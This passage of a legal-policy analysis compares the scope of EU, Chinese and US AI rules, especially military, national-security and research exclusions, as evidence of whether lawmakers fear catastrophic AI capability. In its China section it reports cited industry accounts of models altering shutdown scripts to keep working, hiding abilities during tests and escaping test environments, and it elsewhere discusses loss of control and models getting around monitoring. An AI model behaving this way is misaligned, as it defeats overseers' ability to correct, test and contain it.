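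On the other hand, a ministry normally uses a model through a system, so excluding the system while regulating the model would defeat much of the exclusion's purpose. The first sentence of Article 2(3) is also not limited to systems. If EU officials demanded information about a secret model, the government could object that they were interfering with its power over national security. One reply is that Recital 24 already allows a similar arrangement for dual-use systems, where the supplier must comply but the army remains free to use the product.

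The definition of systemic risk causes another difficulty, because the risk must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the businesses that build on a model or distribute it. A model with one secret customer has almost no value chain, but if it escaped control, it could do as much damage as a model with a million customers.

The Act is harder to apply to a ministry that trains its own model. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) considers the related case of AI companies that use their most capable models only internally, and finds two ways the Act could apply to them. One is to interpret "commercial activity" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The other relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own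 system and puts that system into service.

Neither argument applies well to a ministry, because an army is not a business and the recital would have to operate through a military system that Article 2(3) excludes. A court could still read the wording to mean that the model counts as marketed, but the protection of national-security powers would probably prevent that.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers a contractor that builds ordinary defence models, because Article 2(3) does not mention "models". The omission may be deliberate or a drafting slip. Either way, Article 2(3) is poor evidence that legislators meant to exempt militaries from rules on catastrophic risk, since a legislature with that aim would have had good reason to name the models that pose the risk.

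### The research exclusions

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before an AI system or model reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion applies to companies as well as armies, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's guidelines describe it as consistent with the Act's "market-based logic".

This exclusion matters for loss of control, which could happen in a laboratory before anyone sells the model. Pistillo explains that a company must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the life of a model the Act covers, including during development. That duty may never apply to a model that a ministry does not market.

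Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exception is narrow. He compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year and treats product development separately. By analogy, a small model trained to study dangerous behaviour might qualify. A defence laboratory could use the exception for such a study, but not for a model that also helped intelligence officers with their daily work.

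### The conflict with La Quadrature du Net

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on national laws that made telecommunications companies store and process customers' data for security purposes. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, was one of the parties. The governments argued that Article 4(2) kept such laws outside EU law. The Court disagreed, holding that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. As Vogiatzoglou explains, the exception applies only to what governments do themselves. When a state imposes duties on private companies in an area that EU law covers, EU law applies.

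Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it excludes private companies in the situation where the Court refused to exclude them. Vogiatzoglou argues that this conflicts with the Court's case law, which she ranks above the AI Act, and that a future ruling could narrow the exclusion. Constantino and van der Linden argue only that the Treaty did not require the Union to exempt national security or defence from the Act.

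A narrow reading of the EU Court of Justice's 2020 ruling is easier to defend. The Court was interpreting a telecommunications privacy directive that already placed duties on companies, and it did not decide that every later EU law must cover companies that work on national security. A ruling that the Union may regulate something doesn't oblige it to do so. Buying a model from a contractor also differs from ordering a telephone company to keep records, so the Court might not treat the two alike.

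Even the modest claim weakens the no-power reading for private suppliers, because if the Treaty did not require their exclusion, legislators gave up a power they probably had. The history of the wording suggests why. According to Vogiatzoglou, member states responded to the ruling in 2021 by proposing an almost identical exception in a planned privacy regulation for electronic communications. The text later went into the AI Act, and a related exclusion went into the Council of Europe's AI convention. Because governments first wanted this wording to protect their surveillance powers, it is weak evidence of whether they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe.

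EU data-protection law still applies to some of the work the AI Act excludes, for instance when an intelligence service uses personal data that an internet company collected. But it offers little protection against catastrophic AI capabilities, because helping to design a pathogen doesn't require personal data.

### The 2026 amendments and the limits of EU power

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but left the military and national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. Its purpose was to make the Act easier to apply, so the unchanged exclusion is weak evidence that legislators reconsidered and approved it.

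The regulation also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. These bans fit a concern with commercial harms. But the legislature seems to care about more than faulty products, because it postponed the high-risk requirements while leaving the duties for general-purpose models in force. The official reason for the delay, however, was that technical standards were not ready.

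Both the original Act and the amending regulation rely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. The original Act also relies on a data-protection article for some rules on police use of biometrics and risk assessments. The reliance on Article 114 helps explain why the duties for models are tied to the market. The EU has a clear power to regulate a company that sells a model in several countries, but an army that trains a model for its own use is not selling it. The EU also has influence through funding. Besliu describes two military AI projects that received €18 million and €13.5 million from the European Defence Fund, but no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end.

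The text therefore supports different conclusions about armies and their suppliers. In the worked example, an observer's belief fell only from 0.40 to 0.30 because there was an even chance that the legislature lacked power. A 90% chance would be more reasonable for a ministry's own programmes, and the belief would then fall only to 0.38. For private contractors the chance might be 20%, and the belief would fall to 0.23.

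Both results rest on assumptions that favour the inference. The rules for marketed models are better evidence than the military and national-security exclusion for distinguishing the commercial-harm reading from the wrong-hands reading. A legislature worried only about commercial harms would have had little reason to name biological weapons and loss of control, and one worried only about AI falling into the wrong hands would not have needed to mention loss of control.

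## The text of China's generative AI rules

China's regulators and army both answer to the country's leaders, so the leaders can't argue that they lacked the power to apply their generative AI rules to the army. The EU could make that argument about its members' armies by pointing to its treaties.

### Article 2 and "the public"

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The first paragraph of Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China. The third paragraph, which was not in the April 2023 draft, excludes companies, industry associations, research and educational institutions, public cultural bodies and professional bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

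The list does not mention the army, the police or government ministries. In the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), it ends with 等 ("etc."), so it could include them. Including them would change little, because a body that offers nothing to the public already falls outside the first paragraph.

The Measures do not define "the public", but Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, including through a programmable interface that lets other companies' software use a model. A company can therefore be a provider without running its own chatbot. Foreign services are also covered if they reach the mainland, and Article 20 allows the internet regulator to have them blocked.

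| Use of a model | Do the Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| A company opens a chatbot to anyone in mainland China | Yes |
| A university trains a frontier model that only its own researchers use | No |
| A bank gives its staff a model for writing code | No |
| Army planners use a model from a military laboratory | No, because the public receives no service |
| A company builds a model for the army alone | Probably not, but "the public" has no definition |
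| The army runs a public chatbot to recruit soldiers | Yes, on the wording, because Article 22 covers any organisation |

The EU Act expressly excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could at least argue that its recruitment chatbot qualified. The Chinese Measures limit their scope but contain no express military exclusion, so the Chinese army would have to argue that civilian regulators have no authority over it. National security is also a ground for exclusion in the EU Act, whereas Article 1 of the Measures lists it among their aims.

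The university and the bank matter as much to the inference as the army does. A government that feared catastrophic capability in any hands would have reason to worry about a frontier model in a private laboratory, even if nobody could buy access to it. The Measures do not cover such a model, as the commercial-harm reading predicts. This omission is better evidence for that reading than the army's absence, because it raises no question of military authority.

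### What a public service has to do

Every provider must follow the Measures' rules on unlawful content, discrimination, intellectual property and personal information. Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. That description easily fits a general-purpose chatbot. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) call these two duties the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. They also report that, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services and told developers that they lacked the necessary licences.

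The detailed tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, so companies have good reason to follow it. An assessment covers four main things:

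1. **Training data.** The provider samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors later check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. **Keywords.** The provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and updates it every week.
3. **Answers.** The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all of them.
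4. **Refusals.** The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model should not simply avoid these subjects.

Once a service is running, the provider must stop unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service in serious cases.

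### A test of content, not of capability

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as the theft of trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine, and none of the 31 is a dangerous capability.

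Providers could test whether a model gives out dangerous information about pathogens or malware, but the standard does not require it. Of the 2,000 test questions, 1,130 are allocated by risk, with at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. The provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. Instructions for making a nerve agent might also count as content that endangers national security. But the 90% pass mark is too low for questions about weapons, even if it may be tolerable for insults, because a model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 sampled questions and still pass.

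The method would also miss some dangerous models. It measures how often a model gives unacceptable answers, whereas a capability test would measure what the model can do when a skilled user pushes it or when it has tools. A model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself would pass if it answered the sampled questions acceptably.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that might help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard omit the passage. The committee may have decided that companies could not apply such general advice,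 or that it belonged in another document.

The phrase "commercial harms" only partly describes what these rules address. It fits discrimination and stolen trade secrets, but subversion is a threat to the Party's rule. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. This motive would explain the rules' limited scope without reference to catastrophic risk, because a chatbot can influence millions of citizens, while a model used only by staff officers has no public audience.

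### The Central Military Commission

The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces and, under the Legislation Law, has the power to issue military regulations that apply within them. Article 54 of the Data Security Law (2021) leaves the protection of military data to the Commission, and the Cybersecurity Law (2017) does the same for military networks. Article 1 of the Measures cites both laws as part of their legal basis, so the regulators were working within an existing division of responsibilities.

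The reading that regulators lack power over the military applies to the civilian agencies, but not to the leadership above them. Xi Jinping heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue regulations jointly with the Commission, and the two did so for drone flights a few weeks before the Measures appeared. The national legislature can also bind the armed forces by statute. The Data Security Law, for example, requires the Commission's rules on military data to accord with that law.

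The separate-rules reading therefore has a clear legal basis in China. It is much harder to establish whether the Commission has used its power to restrain dangerous AI, because many of its regulations are unpublished. The Commission could have strict rules on testing models before deployment, or only rules about secrecy and reliability. The Chinese army is adopting AI, so it needs rules of some kind, but this does not show that they deal with catastrophic capability.

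### Documents that deal with catastrophe

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework goes much further than the filing standard. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. As Sheehan and Singer describe it, the document warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To address loss of control, it recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

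TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a warning that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of its progress might escape human control. It cites industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also calls for work on shared principles for handling catastrophic AI risks.

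Neither version is legally binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that version 3.0 is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Version 3.0's guidelines cover the research and development of models, an earlier stage than the Measures cover. It assigns responsibilities to developers, service providers and users, terms broad enough to include a state laboratory, but a standards committee has no power to enforce those responsibilities against the army.

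The Framework is stronger evidence of state intentions if it was written for Chinese officials and companies than if it was written to impress foreign governments. Sheehan and Singer find evidence of both purposes. Version 2.0 came with an official English translation and referred to China's global governance initiative, but TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. They conclude that its audience is mainly domestic. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 launched version 3.0 at the same annual event, which supports their conclusion.

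By contrast, the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI is very general. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, and it does not require developers to test anything. The law still leaves military networks to the Commission.

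### Rules and enforcement in 2026

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links stricter enforcement that year to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025) applies the labelling requirements to online service providers already covered by the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, so they do not extend the law beyond public services. Because the drafters reused the earlier scope, the army's absence from the labelling rules is little new evidence of the government's motives.

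A state-led project to evaluate models might eventually matter more. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models. A benchmark can measure a model before anyone offers it to the public. However, the concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are mostly problems for customers.

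Version 3.0 of the Framework comes closest to covering models that no customer can use, but it is only guidance. Guidance can become binding in China, sometimes quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first Framework, and that some of the resulting standards, those on labelling, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But labelling is a much easier subject than loss of control, and it serves the Party's existing interest in controlling information.

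### How the four readings fare

The no-power reading is weaker for China than for the EU or California, but this adds little support for the commercial-harm reading. Suppose an observer gives a 0.40 probability that China's leaders fear catastrophic capability in any hands. Leaders with that fear would have put military restraints in an order from the Commission, so they would still almost certainly leave the army out of a rule about public content. If the probability of leaving it out is, say, 0.97 for leaders with that fear and 0.99 for leaders without it, the observer's estimate would fall only to about 0.395.

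The treatment of private laboratories is more informative. The Measures and the filing standard do not require companies to test unreleased models for weapons knowledge or loss of control, although leaders who feared the technology itself could have required this. That favours the commercial-harm reading, provided that it includes political control. The Framework is evidence against that reading because it discusses models that resist shutdown, which there was little commercial reason to include. Its warnings about terrorists fit the wrong-hands reading, but its discussion of shutdown does not, because a model that escapes control is dangerous even in the hands of the state.

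Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions, but they think its work on technical countermeasures may be making its concern about safety more than symbolic. A mandatory standard on loss of control that covered unreleased models would be much stronger evidence of fear than another edition of the Framework. Restraining the army would still take a military regulation or a statute, and if the Commission issued a secret regulation, foreign governments might never learn of it.

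## The text of US state and federal rules

Unlike China's leaders, American state legislators have no authority over the armed forces, yet their frontier-AI laws are mainly about catastrophe. The federal government commands the armed forces, and its AI rules for civilian agencies exclude most military systems.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Most duties in SB 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk". To count, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and large enough to pass the threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must also come from a single incident in which a company's frontier model does at least one of the following:

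- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk can arise while a company is developing, storing or using a model, so a model that has never left the company's data centre can count. The Chinese and EU rules depend much more on whether a model reaches the public or the market.

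The definition excludes three sources of risk: information already publicly available in a similar form, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially, and "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added the last exclusion by amendment.

That last exclusion does not cover unlawful federal operations or anything a foreign army does with a Californian model, so both stay within the definition. It is less clear when a risk comes "from" federal activity. If the Pentagon used a model to plan a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to an enemy, the risk would plainly come from the government's activity. If the model escaped control during a lawful exercise, the Pentagon could argue that the exercise created the risk, while California could reply that the escape was not a government activity. If California's argument succeeded, the exclusion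 would mostly cover deliberate use. Loss of control, the danger for which an exemption would reveal most about state intentions, would stay in the definition.

### Contracts, secrets and the other two states

Under a second clause that favours the federal government, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The statute does not define the phrase, but the wording suggests that the company must be unable to obey both the act and the contract. A contract that forbids a company to reveal that a model exists would conflict with a duty to publish a report on it, but a contract that does not mention publicity would leave that duty in place. The clause gives the company some influence over its own duties, since the company can ask for a secrecy term when it negotiates the contract.

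Companies may also remove information from the documents they publish when necessary to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. Companies can make these redactions themselves without an order from the Pentagon.

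New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat the exclusion of lawful federal activity almost word for word, but neither repeats the contract clause.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No | No |
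| Allows national-security redactions in published documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requires an annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

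The repeated exclusion adds little new evidence, because the three laws are not independent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the other two, and Cooley found that New York's amendments brought in California's rule on internal-use summaries. However, New York and Illinois left out California's contract clause. This makes it harder for a company to avoid its duties by citing a contract, although it could still argue that federal law overrides state law.

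### A company that supplies the Pentagon

Most duties under SB 53 still apply, at least in part, to a Californian company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model, sells it to the public and supplies a specially modified version to the Pentagon.

| Duty | What happens to it for the Pentagon's version |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Survives, but the framework need not deal with risks from lawful federal activity |
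| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Survives with redactions, unless the contract forbids publication |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Survives for the company's own use, but does not cover the Pentagon's |
| Report a loss of control, or a theft of the model, that kills or injures someone | Survives, unless a contract or federal secrecy law prevents it |
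| Report other harm from a catastrophic risk | Lapses if the risk came from lawful federal activity |
| Protect employees who report a catastrophic danger | Lapses if the only danger comes from lawful federal activity |

The transparency report is due because the statute counts making a model available to a third party as deployment. The company would have to publish the version's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments, with any necessary redactions. It would have to list restrictions on use only if they are "generally applicable", so it might not have to mention that it had lifted a restriction for the Pentagon alone. If the Pentagon received the model mainly to evaluate it, no report would be due until the Pentagon began using it for other purposes.

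The duty on internal use covers what the company's own staff do. If its engineers used the Pentagon's version of the model to write code and found that the model could get around their monitoring, the resulting risk assessment would belong in the next summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are normally due every three months. The permission to redact applies only to documents that the company publishes, so to cut secrets from this confidential summary, the company would have to rely on the contract clause or on federal secrecy law. The state must restrict access to the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law.

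SB 53's incident-reporting rules can cover military use, because the act excludes federal activity only from its definition of catastrophic risk. Two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" it lists do not refer to that risk. These are theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. If the Pentagon's version of a model escaped control on a test range and killed a technician, the company would have to tell the state within 15 days of finding out. The company might never find out, however, because the act does not require the Pentagon to tell it.

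The case would be similar in New York and Illinois, but without the contract clause the company would have to argue that federal law overrides state law. Illinois also requires an auditor to check whether the company is complying, and the auditor may see unredacted documents. To protect national security, the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

These laws would still apply if the company had built the model only for the Pentagon, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, not by selling one. New York's law would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained for itself, and neither would the Illinois law, which defines "person" in nearly the same words. California's law leaves open whether it would cover such a model, but the US Constitution would protect the Pentagon either way.

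### Why states cannot regulate federal programmes

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. The Supreme Court has developed from it the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which bars a state from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or those who deal with it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court overturned the conviction of a postal employee who had driven a mail truck without a Maryland driving licence, holding that a state could not require federal employees to prove their competence to state officials before doing their work. For the same reason, California could not make the Pentagon pass a state safety test before using a model, unless Congress consented.

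Companies that supply the federal government have less protection from state law than the government itself. North Dakota required suppliers that shipped alcohol to military bases in the state to report their shipments and label the bottles. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld these rules by five votes to four, although they made supplying the bases more expensive. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the rules regulated the suppliers, not the government, and that the state's system as a whole did not discriminate against the government. The case suggests that a state can require safety reports from an AI company even when its customer is the Pentagon. The precedent is imperfect because the Constitution gives states special powers over alcohol, and because a report on a secret model could interfere with military work far more than a label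 on a bottle.

New York and Illinois take a greater legal risk by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a builder whom the federal government had hired to work on an air force base. A defence contractor could argue that the disclosure statement is also a licence. The states could reply that officials do not judge the company's competence and that the company only has to provide information and pay its share of the costs.

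Congress could also override the state laws altogether, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that members of both parties had drafted a bill to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

The states' lack of power over the Pentagon explains why they did not regulate it, but does not fully explain the exclusion. California could probably have required companies to consider what any customer, including the Pentagon, might do with their models. Its legislators chose a wider exclusion than the Constitution clearly required. They may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit, or thought that federal officials were better placed to judge military risks.

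### Laws about catastrophe that still exempt federal activity

The three state laws define the danger they address in terms of weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, and they require regular reports on models that companies use only internally. On the commercial-harm reading, they would instead deal with products and content and ignore models that no customer can buy. All three also provide that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so a loss to investors alone cannot be a catastrophe. These laws still exclude lawful federal activity, so an exemption does not by itself show that lawmakers care only about commercial harms.

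A law's wording can be stronger evidence of a legislature's fears than its exclusion of federal activity, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state legislature fears catastrophe as well as commercial harms. Almost any state legislature would exclude federal activity, so the exclusion leaves that estimate at about 50%. If 60% of legislatures with the fear would define the danger by weapons and loss of control, but only 5% of those without it would, seeing such a definition raises the estimate to about 92%.

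Naming catastrophes in a definition may commit a legislature to little. The laws mostly require disclosure, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. They do not directly forbid a company to release a dangerous model, although it can be fined for breaking its own framework. These are good reasons to doubt that the legislators were very alarmed. They are weaker reasons to think that the legislators were concerned only with commerce, because a law about faulty products would not have needed reports on unreleased models.

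New York's act also exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and Empire AI, a computing consortium of research institutions that the state helps to fund. This exemption is a better test of the inference because New York had the power to regulate both. It fits the commercial-harm reading, since a dangerous model would be no safer in a university. But legislators may have doubted that a university would train a model as large as those of the leading companies, in which case the exemption did not reduce safety.

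### Federal rules for civilian agencies

At the federal level, the president is responsible for both civilian and military agencies, so leaving the military out of a rule is a choice. Federal rules usually draw the line at "national security systems", which federal law defines as computer systems that deal with intelligence, the command of military forces, weapons or classified information, and others that are critical to military or intelligence missions. The term excludes routine administrative systems, so a chatbot that answers Pentagon employees' questions about pay would normally count as civilian technology, while software that helps a general command troops would not.

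President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, which has since been revoked. Its first principle was that AI must be "safe and secure", which it said required standardised evaluations. The order required companies to report on powerful models that could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enable major cyberattacks or evade human control. It also created a council to coordinate federal agencies' use of AI, but excluded national security systems from the council's work. It directed the president's advisers to prepare a separate memorandum on those systems and on military and intelligence uses of AI.

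This is the clearest support in the federal texts for the separate-rules reading. The same order that named loss of control as a danger also excluded military systems from its civilian arrangements and called for separate rules for them. Someone who read only the exclusion would miss that instruction, though the instruction does not show whether the resulting rules restrained anything.

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, used the same dividing line in its instructions to agencies. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025 after a change of president and of AI policy, kept the exclusion.

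However, the budget office's exclusion reveals little about the government's intentions on catastrophic AI capabilities, because the memoranda are mostly about other dangers. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact mainly when officials rely on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as those about benefits or medical care. Applying these rules to a military laboratory would not necessarily have made it check whether a model could design a pathogen or escape control. An official who feared both dangers could therefore have excluded the laboratory and looked for a more suitable rule.

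### The voluntary framework of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, concerns capability much more directly than the budget office's memoranda do. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, companies can ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

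Mondaq (2026), which publishes commentary by law firms, called the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it saw as a brake on innovation. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence or approval, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Outsiders cannot easily judge this claim. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 13 October and that even the range of models it covers was unclear.

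The order fits the wrong-hands reading best. It addresses what a model can do before the public can buy it, which the commercial-harm reading does not predict. But the dangers it describes come from adversaries who steal American technology and criminals who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. It directs the Pentagon and the operators of national security systems to defend their computers, but sets no limits on the AI they use themselves. The framework is for developers outside the government, so a model that the NSA trained for its own use would not go through it.

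An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, points out that the president could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without authority from Congress. States, by contrast, can regulate companies but not the Pentagon. Since the president can order the Pentagon to test its own models, lack of power might explain why the framework is voluntary, but not why the order sets no tests for military AI. The separate-rules reading could still explain that omission, because the president issued two directives on national-security agencies the same month, and those were a more natural place for such tests.

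Later federal steps have also concerned companies. On 30 September, Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. These promises to the White House would not bind a government laboratory.

*美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王大宁, 2026), an article in a Chinese defence newspaper, draws conclusions about American intentions from the June order. It notes that an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days with a model, that some in the industry had pressed for 14, and that the White House settled on 30. The article treats the order as a compromise between innovation and security, but also argues that it gives the NSA a regular way to obtain frontier models early. It describes the aim as a new "AI military-industrial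 complex" that keeps the use of these models in the government's hands. It bases this conclusion on which agencies would run the tests, and does not mention that the order leaves the Pentagon's own models untested.

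## Drafting records: who asked for the exemptions and why

Drafts, negotiating papers and committee analyses can show who asked for an exemption and what reasons they gave. The EU's record is the most complete. California's record contains little about the federal exclusion, and China has published its drafts but not the discussions behind them.

### How the EU exclusion grew

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. According to France, the Commission thought national security lay outside the Act by its nature.

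The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a table of written comments from 17 governments, which the Council later published in part. The Netherlands, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Spain all asked for an explicit national-security exclusion in the AI Act, most of them on the grounds that the treaties leave national security to the member states.

Other comments explain why the governments didn't rely on the treaties alone. Sweden wrote that the EU court's recent rulings on telecommunications data showed Article 4(2) by itself might not keep security measures outside an EU law. France reported that several institutions had the same fear. Czechia objected that the Commission's text would cover a security agency that bought its software from a company but not one that wrote its own. It also thought exclusive military use would be hard to establish, since a system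 built for air and space defence might also work against an asteroid.

These comments weaken the no-power reading. A government that was sure the Union had no power over its security agencies and their suppliers would have had little need for a clause exempting them. Slovakia was unsure enough to propose asking the Council's lawyers whether the Union could regulate private companies that supply AI to national-security bodies.

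In their comments, Sweden and Czechia pointed to the Council's February 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, the planned privacy law for electronic communications. That draft excluded activities outside the scope of Union law and "in any event" those concerning national security and defence, whoever carried them out. Sweden proposed nearly the same words for the AI Act, and by the end of 2022 the Council had adopted a similar version. The two countries' comments support Vogiatzoglou's account, on Verfassungsblog, of where the wording came from.

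| Version | What it excludes | Must the purpose be exclusive? | Does it expressly extend to private contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Military systems | Yes | No |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Military and national-security systems | Yes | No |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence and national-security systems, and others used for activities outside EU law | No | Yes |
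| Spanish compromise, November 2023 | Military and defence systems, and others used for activities outside EU law. On national and public security, it only protects the member states' powers | No | Yes |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence and national-security systems | Yes | Yes |

Slovenia and Spain wrote compromise texts because each held the Council's rotating six-month presidency. Slovenia's progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), gives the treaty as the only reason for adding national security. For military systems, the Slovenian text used the argument from international law now in Recital 24. Estonia had made a narrower suggestion in its comments, that the preamble should leave lethal autonomous weapons to international law.

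The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the will of "a number of Member States", so the unanimous vote doesn't show that every government wanted them.

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's military exclusion unchanged and did not add one for national security. By November, Parliament seemed to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording, according to a Spanish presidency note (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Spain therefore suggested keeping the full exclusion for military and defence systems and using softer language for national security.

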